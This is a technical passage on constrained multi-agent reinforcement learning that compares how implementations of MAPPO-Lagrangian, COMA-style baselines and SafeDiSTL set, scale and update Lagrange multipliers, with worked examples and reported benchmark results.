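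The following table compares these rules for an agent that stays 20 over its limit. It assumes five updates per iteration for the first three rows and one for SafePO.

| Version | Start | Learning rate | $\lambda$ after 1 iteration | $\lambda$ after 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode, with reset | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Pseudocode, without reset | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
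| Released settings | 0.78 | 0.0000001 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| SafePO's general module | 0.001 | 0.035, with Adam | 0.036 | 3.501 |

These differences are large enough that two programs called MAPPO-Lagrangian may have little in common. Even within SafePO, the general module's settings may not apply to the multi-agent version. According to SafePO's *Algorithms Training*, the library implements each algorithm in a single file and keeps the multi-agent ones in a separate folder, so a user has to look for the multiplier's settings in the MAPPO-Lagrangian file.

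Other implementations usually use a persistent multiplier. OmniSafe, another open-source library, updates its multiplier before each policy update in its single-agent version of the method. Zheng and colleagues use one persistent multiplier for the whole team and update it after the policy, based on the team's measured cost. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a starting value or learning rate that is too large can lead to low reward, and one that is too small can lead to broken constraints.

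### How scaling changes the multiplier's meaning

The effect of a multiplier of 0.78 depends on the scale of the advantages. Many PPO implementations normalize advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If this is done separately for reward and cost, it changes their relative weight. Suppose the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 10 and the cost advantages have one of 0.5. After separate normalization, a multiplier of 0.78 has the same effect as $0.78 \times 10 / 0.5 = 15.6$ in the original units. This effective weight also changes during training as the two standard deviations change.

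Combining the advantages before normalizing them avoids this problem, because the division then scales the reward and cost advantages by the same factor. Subtracting the mean can still change the sign of individual combined advantages, but it shifts all of them by the same amount.

SafePO's general module and OmniSafe's single-agent version divide the combined advantage by $1 + \lambda$:

$$\frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

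This keeps the sign of the combined advantage but makes it a weighted average of the reward advantage and the negative of the cost advantage, so a large multiplier cannot produce an enormous advantage. The weights are 0.56 for reward and 0.44 for cost at $\lambda = 0.78$, and 0.1 and 0.9 at $\lambda = 9$.

The environment may also rescale the numbers. SafePO has separate options to normalize observations, rewards and costs. In its developers' tests, normalizing observations consistently helped, while normalizing rewards sometimes made results worse. If a program rescales costs, the engineer has to make sure it still compares the limit with the original cost, because a limit of 25 collisions doesn't apply to a cost measured in standard deviations.

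### Checking an implementation

An engineer can settle most of these questions by reading the training loop and answering the following:

- What value does $\lambda$ start from, and does any line set it back during training?
- Does the policy update use the latest $\lambda$, or did the program compute the combined advantage before $\lambda$ changed?
- Does the excess come from measured costs or from a critic, and is it a discounted total, a plain total or a cost per step?
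- How many times does $\lambda$ update per batch, with what learning rate and which optimizer?
- Does the program normalize reward and cost advantages separately?

Plotting each agent's $\lambda$, cost and limit during training also helps. If $\lambda$ stays flat while the cost remains well above the limit, the multiplier is not working.

Another test, which requires no knowledge of the code, is to train the team twice from the same random seed, once with a very loose cost limit and once with a strict one. If the policies are nearly the same even though the loose run's cost is above the strict limit, the program is applying a fixed penalty or none at all. This is the expected result with the released settings.

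### What the method gives up and what it gains

MAPPO-Lagrangian is even further than MACPO from the idealized procedure that Gu and colleagues' theorem covers, although their abstract claims that both methods guarantee rising reward and satisfied limits at every iteration. Clipping does not enforce a trust region, so the bounds on reward and cost no longer apply. Without a line search or a recovery step, each agent keeps whatever policy it has after the last gradient step. An agent far over its limit continues to pursue reward, with a deduction for cost, until its multiplier is large enough for cost to outweigh reward.

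Even a well-tuned multiplier therefore responds to violations only after they occur. Gu and colleagues describe MACPO's constraints as hard and MAPPO-Lagrangian's safety awareness as soft. They observed the difference early in training, when MACPO's costs fell more steadily. An engineer training MAPPO-Lagrangian on real machines would need a separate safeguard.

In return, the method needs only first derivatives. It doesn't use MACPO's matrix of second derivatives, conjugate gradient method or line search, so a programmer who already has sequential PPO can add it by writing cost critics, one subtraction and a multiplier update. It also trains faster. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* leaves MACPO out of its comparison because earlier tests had found that MACPO performed similarly but took much longer to train.

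MAPPO-Lagrangian's simpler design helps most when agents have several constraints. Each additional constraint requires one more critic, one more multiplier and one more term in the subtraction, while MACPO's published recovery step handles only one constraint per agent.

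## Working out which agent caused a violation

Gu and colleagues penalize each agent only for its own costs, so neither of their methods needs to identify which agent caused a violation. With a shared cost, all three robots receive the same penalty when the load touches an obstacle, including those that should keep driving, so the load may stop. Credit assignment for costs is meant to penalize each agent only for its own contribution.

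### Noise from teammates and from delay

Suppose the load approaches an obstacle and only robot 1 stands where it can affect the outcome. Robot 1's average expected cost is 9.4, and an action's cost advantage is the difference between its expected cost and that average.

| Robot 1's action | Probability | Expected total cost | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.7 | 12 | +2.6 |
| Push aside | 0.2 | 2 | −7.4 |
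| Brake | 0.1 | 6 | −3.4 |

With a shared cost, robots 2 and 3 also receive the number in the last column, whatever they did. Over enough data, these wrongly assigned numbers average out to zero. But if the team is in this situation only 100 times and robot 2 brakes in ten of them, the average number it receives for braking will typically be about 1.3 away from zero. At a multiplier of 0.78, that error can cancel a real reward advantage of 1.

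*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows that when an agent's gradient relies on a critic of everyone's actions, its excess variance grows linearly with the number of agents and quadratically with the size of their individual advantages. For example, if each agent's action adds or removes one unit of cost at random, teammates contribute a variance of 2 in a team of three and 9 in a team of ten. An agent in the larger team therefore needs 4.5 times as much data for the same accuracy.

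The delay between an action and a violation makes it even harder to tell which agent was responsible. In the transport simulation of Zheng and colleagues, the load is 50 times as heavy as a robot. Ignoring drag, one robot pushing at full force along one axis for one control step changes the load's speed by about 1 mm per second, so a collision results from many earlier pushes. The cost critic passes the cost signal back to those pushes, but the teammates' actions in between add noise.

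An action can also do harm by changing how teammates respond later. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by weighting the direct effect of an agent's action by its influence on later responses.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) raises the related objection that a single agent's multiplier responds to expected cost, which averages over all runs. If the limit is 10 and two runs have costs of 4 and 18, the average is 11, so the multiplier rises and increases the penalty on cost in both runs, although only one exceeded the limit. The paper proposes adding the cost so far to the state and penalizing the reward directly. A policy can then distinguish a run that has nearly used up its limit from one that has not, but the engineer may again have to tune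 the penalty for each task.

### Counterfactual baselines

An older approach, difference rewards, compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had taken a default action. This requires an extra simulation for each agent, and the default can be hard to choose. Even applying no force can cause a violation, because a robot that stops pushing may let a heavy load drift into a wall.

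Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both difficulties with a method called COMA. It trains a centralized critic on joint actions, then compares the agent's actual action with the average over all its possible actions while keeping its teammates' actions fixed. They developed it for rewards. Applied to cost, the formula is

$$A_C^i(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid s)\, Q_C(s, a^{-i}, b)$$

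where $a^{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actual actions and $b$ runs through agent $i$'s options. The sum is the counterfactual baseline.

Suppose all three robots drive on in the example above. Robot 1's baseline is 9.4, so its cost advantage is $12 - 9.4 = 2.6$. Robot 2's baseline is 12 because, when robot 1 drives on, the cost is 12 whatever robot 2 does. Robot 2's cost advantage is therefore zero, and so is robot 3's.

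The baseline does not depend on the action the agent took, so subtracting it reduces noise in the gradient without changing the gradient's expected value. It also needs little computation, because the critic takes the teammates' actions as input and returns a value for each of the agent's own actions. With five actions each, ten robots have nearly 10 million joint actions, but the critic needs only five outputs.

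In Foerster and colleagues' tests on StarCraft battles, COMA performed better on average than the other actor-critic methods. Kuba and colleagues showed that COMA's baseline reduces the noise from teammates but leaves the noise from an agent's own exploration. They derived the baseline that gives the lowest possible variance, and an approximation of it improved both COMA and multi-agent PPO on StarCraft and MuJoCo tasks. Those tests concerned reward, so they do not establish how much the same change would help with a cost limit.

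### What changes when the baseline applies to cost

Reward and cost need separate counterfactual estimates because the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps changing. A critic trained on reward minus weighted cost would be out of date after every multiplier update, whereas each agent can combine separate estimates using the latest $\lambda$. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this structure for several objectives. One critic predicts a value for each objective, and each agent receives a separate counterfactual credit for each. Their weights represent preferences and do not enforce a limit, but the critic design would also work for reward and cost.

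Agents' counterfactual cost advantages generally do not add up to the team's cost. In the two-agent game, the team incurs a cost of 1 unless both agents choose 0. If both choose 1, neither could have prevented the cost alone, so both have a counterfactual cost advantage of zero despite the violation. Agents that nearly always choose 1 will rarely see a sample in which changing their own action would have helped. The multiplier therefore has to use the team's measured cost, since the agents' advantages could sum to zero even when there is a violation.

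The sequential terms that Lei and colleagues use do add up to the joint advantage, but they depend on the order of the agents. Averaging them over every order gives the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint outcome. In the earlier example of three interchangeable robots whose pushes had advantages of +6, −3 and −12, each robot would receive −3. But computing exact Shapley values requires the outcome for every subset of agents, and ten agents have 1,024 subsets.

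Rare violations are also hard to attribute. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that COMA's baseline is accurate only if the agent has tried each alternative action often enough in the same state. A safe policy seldom tries dangerous actions, so the critic has the least data about the actions that matter most. Robots also choose forces from a continuous range and cannot try every value. Foerster and colleagues suggest approximating the baseline's sum over actions by averaging over randomly drawn ones, but this still depends on the critic's predictions for actions the agent may never have tried.

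Even a perfect counterfactual baseline does not coordinate the agents. Suppose contact is less likely whenever any one of the three robots eases off. Each robot then has a positive cost advantage for driving on, given what its teammates usually do. All three may correctly learn to ease off, which stops the load, although the team would do better if one pushed aside and the others kept driving.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests building attribution into the cost by penalizing each agent for the extra risk it adds to the team. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) takes a similar approach, dividing a joint penalty into individual penalties so that each robot can compute its own policy. The method assumes that the robots' tasks are otherwise independent, so it does not suit robots that push the same load, though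 it may suit robots with separate jobs in one warehouse.

### Large anonymous populations

In a harbour with hundreds of ships, only the number of ships in each zone may matter. *Credit Assignment For Collective Multiagent RL With Global Rewards* applied difference rewards to such populations, with tests on taxi fleets and patrols. Ling, Singh and colleagues (2022) added constraints in *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population* and found that a standard Lagrangian method performed poorly because it did not identify the agents that contributed most to violations.

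Counterfactual questions are much easier to answer when the cost depends only on the number of agents. If a zone can safely hold 10 ships and contains 12, the cost might be the excess, 2. With one ship fewer, the cost would be 1, so a single calculation shows that each of the 12 ships has a marginal cost of 1. Ships elsewhere have none. The 12 ships still need a randomized policy, in which each leaves with a probability of about one sixth, because the zone would be empty if they all reacted in the same way.

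Ling and colleagues' solution builds on fictitious play, in which agents learn to respond to the others' average past behaviour. According to Ling (2023), in *Reinforcement learning for sequential decision making with constraints*, the method uses Lagrangian relaxation to assign credit for both the objective and the constraints. On ship traffic and vehicle routing, it kept violations low and needed much less data than the best earlier methods. The method depends on agents being interchangeable. Robots around a load are not interchangeable, because the robot beside the obstacle can do things that the robot behind the load cannot.

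### How SafeDiSTL divides a violation

SafeDiSTL, a method by Zheng and colleagues, handles teams in which positions and physical connections matter. It differentiates through a simulator to compute how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, rather than estimating this with a learned critic.

It starts from a rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements that extend over time. For the load, the rule is "always keep at least 2 cm from every obstacle". The rule's robustness is the smallest margin during the run. If the load's clearance is 5, 1 and 3 cm at successive steps, the margins are 3, −1 and 1 cm, and the robustness is −1 cm. Positive robustness means that the run obeyed the rule. With $g_j$ as the margin for obstacle $j$, the robustness and the cost of a run are

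$$\rho = \min_t \min_j\, g_j(s_{t+1}), \qquad C = \max(0, -\rho)$$

Zheng and colleagues spread this cost over the run with the running maximum described earlier, so a step has a cost only if it makes the worst violation worse. They then compute each agent's sensitivity at each step:

$$z_t^i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial (-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a_t^i} \right\rVert$$

This measures how much a small change in the robot's action would change the violation, following the effect through all later states while every other recorded action stays the same. It accounts for the load's momentum but not for how teammates would have reacted.

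The tilde marks a smooth version of the minimum. An exact minimum usually passes its whole derivative through one obstacle at one moment, even if another moment was nearly as bad. The smooth version spreads it out:

$$\tilde\rho = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_t \sum_j \exp\big(-\beta\, g_j(s_{t+1})\big)$$

If the violations are 1.0 and 0.8 cm at two moments and negligible at the others, then with $\beta = 5$ per cm the first moment gets 73% of the derivative and the second gets 27%. A larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the exact minimum. The smooth version supplies only the derivatives, while the cost uses the exact margins.

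The sensitivities determine how to divide the cost. Let $\Delta c_t$ be the increase in the worst violation at step $t$. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ pays

$$\tilde c_t^{\,i} = n\, \Delta c_t\, w_t^i, \qquad w_t^i = \frac{z_t^i}{\sum_j z_t^j}$$

Suppose the worst violation grows by 0.3 cm and the three sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1.

| Robot | Sensitivity | Weight | SafeDiSTL charge | Uniform charge |
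|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Mean | – | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The factor of 3 keeps the mean charge equal to the original increment. If all the sensitivities are practically zero, the robots share the charge equally.

Training then follows MAPPO with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. A cost critic predicts each robot's future costs from that robot's observation and the worst violation so far. A centralized cost critic predicts the team's mean cost, and an extra loss term keeps the average of the individual predictions close to it. Each robot's combined advantage is $A_R - \lambda A_C^i$, where $A_R$ is the reward advantage shared by the team and $A_C^i$ is the robot's own cost advantage.

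The load constraint still has just one multiplier, which responds to the average cost of complete runs before that cost is divided among the robots. Using the robots' individual charges instead would be misleading. If the limit were 0.4 and the whole run had the cost in the table, robot 1's charge would be above the limit and robot 3's far below it, but the team's cost would be 0.1 under the limit. Constraints on individual robots, such as each robot's distance from a wall, keep separate critics and multipliers, so dividing the load cost among the robots cannot cancel them.

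### Results on transport

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAPPO trained on reward alone, using six random seeds for each method. In the transport task, three robots had 500 control steps to push a square load around one, two or three obstacles. Training lasted 15 million simulation steps, followed by 500 test runs for each combination of seed and number of obstacles. A run counted as a safe success if the load reached the goal and kept its 2 cm clearance throughout.

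They also trained versions that kept the running-maximum cost but penalized all robots equally. The table shows the version that updated its multiplier in fixed steps.

| Obstacles | Method | Reached goal | Kept clearance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 1 | MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| 1 | Uniform attribution | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
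| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 26.6% | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 2 | Uniform attribution | 0.7% | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | SafeDiSTL | 23.8% | 55.4% | 16.2% |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 17.1% | 21.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | Uniform attribution | 0.0% | 62.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |

With one obstacle and uniform attribution, the load usually stayed clear of the obstacle but almost never reached the goal, which is the failure that motivated the method. With SafeDiSTL, the load stayed clear slightly more often and reached the goal in 42.2% of runs. The best of the four uniform versions, which used a different optimizer for the multiplier, achieved only 5.6% safe success.

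This is strong evidence that the weights matter, but it does not show why. The weights may reduce noise. They may also keep the team moving by giving smaller penalties to robots with little influence, even when those robots could lower the cost a little by easing off.

The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. With two obstacles, SafeDiSTL's safe success had a standard deviation of 11.0 percentage points across seeds, so the result of one training run is a poor predictor of another's. With three obstacles, only 17.4% of its runs satisfied the constraint, fewer than with MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its lead in safe success was 1.3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance with six seeds.

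### Results on navigation and traffic

In the navigation task, four agents had to pass through two staggered openings without losing radio contact. The rule limited each link in the shortest network connecting all four to 3.325 m. To reach the goal, all four had to stay inside the destination for the last 20 steps.

SafeDiSTL reached the goal in 71.9% of runs and succeeded safely in 43.9%, compared with 53.0% and 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The two methods kept the network connected about equally often, in 54.7% and 56.6% of runs respectively. MACPO succeeded safely in 4.4% of runs and MAPPO in 0.8%.

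Under uniform attribution, the agents here mostly ignored the constraint instead of becoming too cautious. With the running-maximum cost and fixed multiplier steps, they reached the goal in 54.3% of runs but stayed connected in only 2.6%. Poor credit assignment could cause this, but so could a multiplier that is too small or has reached its cap. When Zheng and colleagues counted the violation as a cost at every step, the uniform version stayed connected in 90.4% of runs but reached the goal in just 12.6%.

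The traffic task gave the clearest evidence against attribution. Six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared city centre from the surrounding regions. According to the simulation's flow formula, traffic through the centre peaks at about 6.3 vehicles per second when roughly 3,400 vehicles are there, and falls to 1 per second at the limit of about 8,786 vehicles. The table gives results relative to MAPPO, which ignored the limit.

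| Method | Completed trips | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MACPO | 0.476 | 0.000 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.425 | 0.009 |
| Uniform attribution | 0.786 | 0.005 |
| SafeDiSTL | 0.714 | 0.003 |

SafeDiSTL completed 50% more trips than MACPO and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian. But uniform attribution, again with the running-maximum cost and fixed multiplier steps, completed even more, and the difference in overload between it and SafeDiSTL was well within the variation between seeds. One likely reason is that the six regions have similar roles. Every vehicle admitted to the centre adds to the same total, so attributing the violation equally may already be close to correct. Most of the improvement over the older methods on this task must come from something other than attribution.

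### Limits of sensitivity-based charges

SafeDiSTL differs from MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in more than attribution. SafeDiSTL, MAPPO and the uniform versions train one policy network that all the agents share, whereas MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train one per agent. In the transport task, a shared network therefore learns from three robots' experience instead of one robot's. The two older methods also use a cost for every violating step instead of the running maximum. Comparing SafeDiSTL with the uniform versions that use the running-maximum cost is therefore the better test of attribution.

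SafeDiSTL's charges always average to the team's cost, but Zheng and colleagues warn that the resulting gradient may still be biased. An agent can reduce its charge by reducing its influence. Suppose robot 1 in the worked example moves away from the load, its sensitivity drops from 6 to 0, and the violation increment grows from 0.3 to 0.5. Robot 1's charge falls from 0.54 to 0 even though the team is worse off, and the other two robots are charged 1.125 and 0.375. COMA's baseline avoids this incentive without needing the simulator that SafeDiSTL relies on, but it leaves the expected gradient unchanged only when its learned critic is accurate.

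Sensitivity also doesn't distinguish actions that worsen a violation from actions that reduce it. A robot pushing the load hard away from an obstacle may have the greatest influence on the violation and so receive the largest penalty, even though it is preventing a worse collision. It can still learn that pushing harder lowers its penalty, but its teammates receive little penalty for steering the load toward the obstacle.

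The weights at a given step measure how the actions at that step affect the violation from then on, so they can also miss an agent whose earlier action caused it. Suppose robot 1 shoves the load towards an obstacle and then loses contact with it. If the violation begins 50 steps later, robot 1 no longer has any influence, and the weights assign it none of the cost. The cost critics trace the cost assigned to each robot back to that robot's own earlier actions, so they cannot link another robot's share to robot 1's shove.

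The units of the actions also affect the result. If one robot's command is in newtons and another's is in kilonewtons, a one-unit change is a thousand times larger for the second robot, which inflates its sensitivity by the same factor. An engineer with a mixed team should therefore put all actions on comparable scales before comparing sensitivities.

The method needs a simulator whose outcomes change smoothly with the actions, which is difficult when objects repeatedly touch and separate. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivities by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation. Three robots with two-dimensional actions and 500 steps would need 3,000 extra simulations per run. An engineer can avoid most of these by testing only the steps at which the worst violation grows, since the method penalizes actions only at those steps. The trained policies don't need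 the simulator to choose actions, but Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested them on real robots.

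## Setting how fast the multiplier moves

The multiplier determines how much a shared cost counts against reward, however a method divides that cost among the agents. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained single agents on eight simulated robot tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and found that the best one depended heavily on the task. Even within a task, tightening the limit by one unit reduced reward much more at some limits than at others. A learned multiplier is supposed to reach the right value by itself, but whether it does so in time depends on how the engineer sets it up.

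### How the multiplier's rise bounds the average cost

Let $C_k$ be the measured cost at update $k$. The standard update never leaves $\lambda$ below $\lambda_k + \eta(C_k - d)$, because the only other thing it does is replace negative values with zero. Rearranging gives

$$C_k - d \le \frac{\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda_k}{\eta}$$

Adding this up over $K$ updates cancels every multiplier except the first and the last:

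$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (C_k - d) \le \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

With $\eta = 0.001$, $K = 1000$ and a rise of 2 in the multiplier, the average cost is at most 2 above the limit. If the multiplier levels off, or grows more slowly than the number of updates, the bound on this excess shrinks towards zero and the long-run average cost meets the limit.

The bound applies to the average cost over episodes, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Suppose the limit is 20 and each update uses one episode. If half the episodes cost 44 and the other half cost nothing, the average excess is 2, exactly what the bound allows, even though half the episodes cost more than twice the limit. The average also covers every policy the team used during training, so the last one, which the engineer wants to deploy, may have a high cost.

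As long as $\lambda$ never reaches zero, the bound is an equality, so raising the multiplier from $\lambda_0$ to a useful value $\lambda^*$ takes a total excess of $(\lambda^* - \lambda_0)/\eta$. A multiplier that starts too low rises only when the constraint is violated, and a smaller step size $\eta$ means more total violation before it reaches $\lambda^*$.

### Starting value

When the multiplier starts near zero, the team learns the task first but violates the constraints early in training. In the training curves, cost rises well above the limit and falls only after $\lambda$ has grown large enough.

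If $\lambda$ starts too high, reward and cost both stay low while it drifts down. Cost cannot be negative, so each update lowers $\lambda$ by at most $\eta d$, where $d$ is the cost limit. A high start is therefore riskier when the limit is strict. With $\eta = 0.001$, a start that is 5 too high takes at least 500 updates to correct if the limit is 10, and at least 25,000 if the limit is 0.2.

### Step size

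An engineer can estimate the step size from the length of the run. Suppose a few short runs with fixed weights suggest that $\lambda$ should end near 1, and the full run has 1,000 updates. A step size of 0.0005 raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 if cost exceeds the limit by an average of 2. A step size of 0.00005 would need an average excess of 20. If the excess is smaller than that, the training curves show $\lambda$ still rising and cost still above the limit at the end of the run.

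*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a multi-agent analysis with many constraints, also ties the step size to the length of the run. It uses a step of $\beta/\sqrt{K}$ for a run of $K$ updates and starts every multiplier at zero. The bound on each average excess is then $\lambda_K/(\beta\sqrt{K})$, so a run four times as long halves the bound if the multiplier ends at the same value.

If the multiplier's step size is too large, cost and the multiplier oscillate. The multiplier $\lambda$ keeps growing until cost is back at the limit, so it peaks just when the team no longer needs a larger penalty. Cost then falls far below the limit, and $\lambda$ comes down too late to stop the next rise. The team acts on unsafe policies during these swings, as Meng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIDENT*. They replaced their own safety step, which requires progress towards the limit at every update,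 with a plain Lagrangian. In a simulated drone network, the sum of two violation rates rose from 1.4% to 8.3%, with almost no change in reward.

Swings can also come from the duality gap, and a smaller step does not stop those.

### PID control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized the standard update as integral control, which reacts only to accumulated error. They added the two other terms of a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. With $e_k = C_k - d$ as the current excess, the multiplier becomes

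$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\, e_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\, \max(0,\ C_k - C_{k-1})\big)$$

Here $I_k$ is the running sum of the excess, with the sum kept at or above zero. The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term raises $\lambda$ as soon as cost starts to climb, even if cost is still below the limit.

In the first example of a multiplier update, costs of 30, 18 and 8 against a limit of 10 gave multipliers of 0.20, 0.28 and 0.26. With $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ all set to 0.01, the same costs would give 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. The penalty is stronger at the start and begins to ease while cost is still falling.

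Stooke and colleagues reported the best results of the time on Safety Gym, a set of single-robot tasks. Later evidence is mixed. Spoor and colleagues compared the plain update with a controller whose derivative term they switched off, using four navigation tasks. With a limit of 10, the plain update ended within the limit on all four tasks and the controller on one. With a limit of 25, the controller ended within the limit on three tasks and the plain update on one, though the plain update exceeded it by less than 2 on the others. PID control also requires choosing three coefficients instead of one step size. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries to reduce this tuning with a rule that estimates disturbances during training and compensates for them.

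### Cap

Many programs cap $\lambda$ so that the penalty cannot outweigh the reward during a long violation. If the cap is too low, $\lambda$ reaches it and stays there while the cost remains above its limit.

A cap also invalidates the bound on average cost, because the derivation requires every excess to raise $\lambda$ by the full amount, which no longer happens at the cap. It is a good sign if $\lambda$ levels off below the cap, but evidence of failure if it levels off at the cap.

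*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cap by testing fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and taking the largest value up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return without a penalty. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five single-agent tasks, so a cap copied from another task could be far off. The learned multipliers peaked on average at 25% to 46% of the cap, so they still had room to rise.

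### Scaling of advantages

Standardizing reward and cost advantages separately changes their relative weight, but it makes $\lambda = 1$ easy to interpret, because one standard deviation of the cost advantage then counts as much as one of the reward advantage. It also makes the policy update independent of the units of cost.

When violations become rare, most cost advantages are close to zero apart from the critic's errors, and standardizing can enlarge these errors until they compete with the reward. In the training curves, reward then stagnates or falls even though cost is near zero and $\lambda$ has not changed. Logging the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages before the division reveals the problem.

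Without scaling, a large multiplier makes the combined advantages large too. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* warns that this can destabilize learning by forcing aggressive policy steps. A KL divergence that jumps whenever $\lambda$ rises is the sign of this problem. The usual remedy is to divide the combined advantage by $1 + \lambda$.

Exceeding a cost limit by 5 is minor if the limit is 400 but serious if it is 1. Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the excess by the limit before multiplying by the step size. With the same step size, a cost 50% over its limit then raises the multiplier by the same amount on any task. This works only for limits above zero.

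### Which cost the update uses

The multiplier should respond to the constrained cost, measured on complete episodes. If it responds to a predicted cost instead, it can settle while the curves show predicted cost at the limit and measured cost still above it.

Shmueli and Shperberg, in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, measured how large this error can be. Their agents train in a learned simulator, and the policy updates never use real cost. The simulator underestimated cost in 17 of 18 runs, and by about a third in two of the settings. They therefore update the multiplier from real episodes, so that if it settles, the real cost is within the limit.

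Averaging several episodes per update keeps $\lambda$ from becoming jagged, since the cost of a single episode is noisy. Running simulations in parallel adds a small bias, because short episodes finish first and may have unusually low or high costs. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that with $W$ simulations and a maximum episode cost of $C_{\max}$, the expected errors add up to at most $2(W-1)C_{\max}$ over the whole run. With four simulations and a maximum cost of 8, this bound is 48, which is negligible over thousands of episodes.

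Updating the multiplier from measured cost cannot correct a policy update that has no information about cost. Suppose an unsafe action has a reward 1 higher than a safe one, and the simulator predicts zero cost for both. The agents then choose the unsafe action at any $\lambda$, so the multiplier keeps rising at a constant rate and the measured cost does not change.

### One team multiplier or several

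A shared cost needs only one multiplier, but using one multiplier for several individual limits hides violations. The team's average cost stays at the limit and $\lambda$ is steady, while the agents' individual costs diverge and one remains above its limit.

Zheng and colleagues update each robot's multipliers from that robot's average shortfall. The bound on average cost therefore holds for each limit separately, provided no multiplier reaches its cap. Different multipliers may also need different step sizes. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* has separate coefficients for its two groups of limits and sets them equal only for the theoretical analysis.

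### Tests on StarCraft and HalfCheetah

In October 2026, Shmueli and Shperberg published a direct comparison of multiplier rules. One test was a StarCraft battle of eight soldiers against eight. The cost was the number of soldiers lost, plus the number of survivors if the episode ended with enemies still alive. The cost limit was 0. They standardized advantages separately. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 interactions.

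| Multiplier rule | Cost | Battles won | Final $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.28 | 63% | 0 |
| Learned from simulated cost | 2.49 | 95% | 0.22 |
| Learned from measured cost | 2.05 | 95% | 0.54 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% | 1 |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% | 5 |
| PID | 8.00 | 0% | 8.28 |

No rule met the limit. A moderate penalty more than halved the losses and raised the share of battles won, presumably because a team that keeps more of its soldiers fights better. The difference between the fixed weight of 1 and the learned multiplier is within the variation between runs.

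The PID controller failed because its proportional coefficient was 1, a value Shmueli and Shperberg had chosen for robot tasks. An untrained team loses all eight soldiers, which gives a cost of 8, so the multiplier $\lambda$ jumped to 8 within 600 interactions, before the agents had learned to fight. They learned to avoid combat instead, and the episodes timed out with enemies alive. That outcome also has a cost of 8, so $\lambda$ stayed at 8. A coefficient of 0.125 would have started $\lambda$ near 1.

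The learned multiplier was correct but rose slowly. In each episode, it increased by 0.00004 for every unit of cost above the limit. Because the limit was 0, the multiplier could never fall, and it took about 13,500 units of cost to reach 0.54.

The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. Two agents share control of its six joints, and the robot incurs cost while it runs faster than a set speed. Shmueli and Shperberg tried a strict cost limit of 5 and a loose one of 25, again with three runs per setting and 1 million interactions.

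| Multiplier rule | Reward, limit 5 | Cost, limit 5 | Reward, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, start at 0.0001 | 1,974 | 18.2 | 2,527 | 16.6 |
| Learned, start at 1 | 2,266 | 4.0 | 2,605 | 19.1 |
| Learned, step ten times larger | 1,481 | 4.6 | 1,149 | 0.0 |
| Learned from simulated cost | 1,971 | 29.1 | 1,913 | 87.0 |
| PID | 2,077 | 6.1 | 1,555 | 25.3 |
| Fixed at 1, first set of runs | 1,954 | 0.6 | 2,282 | 2.7 |
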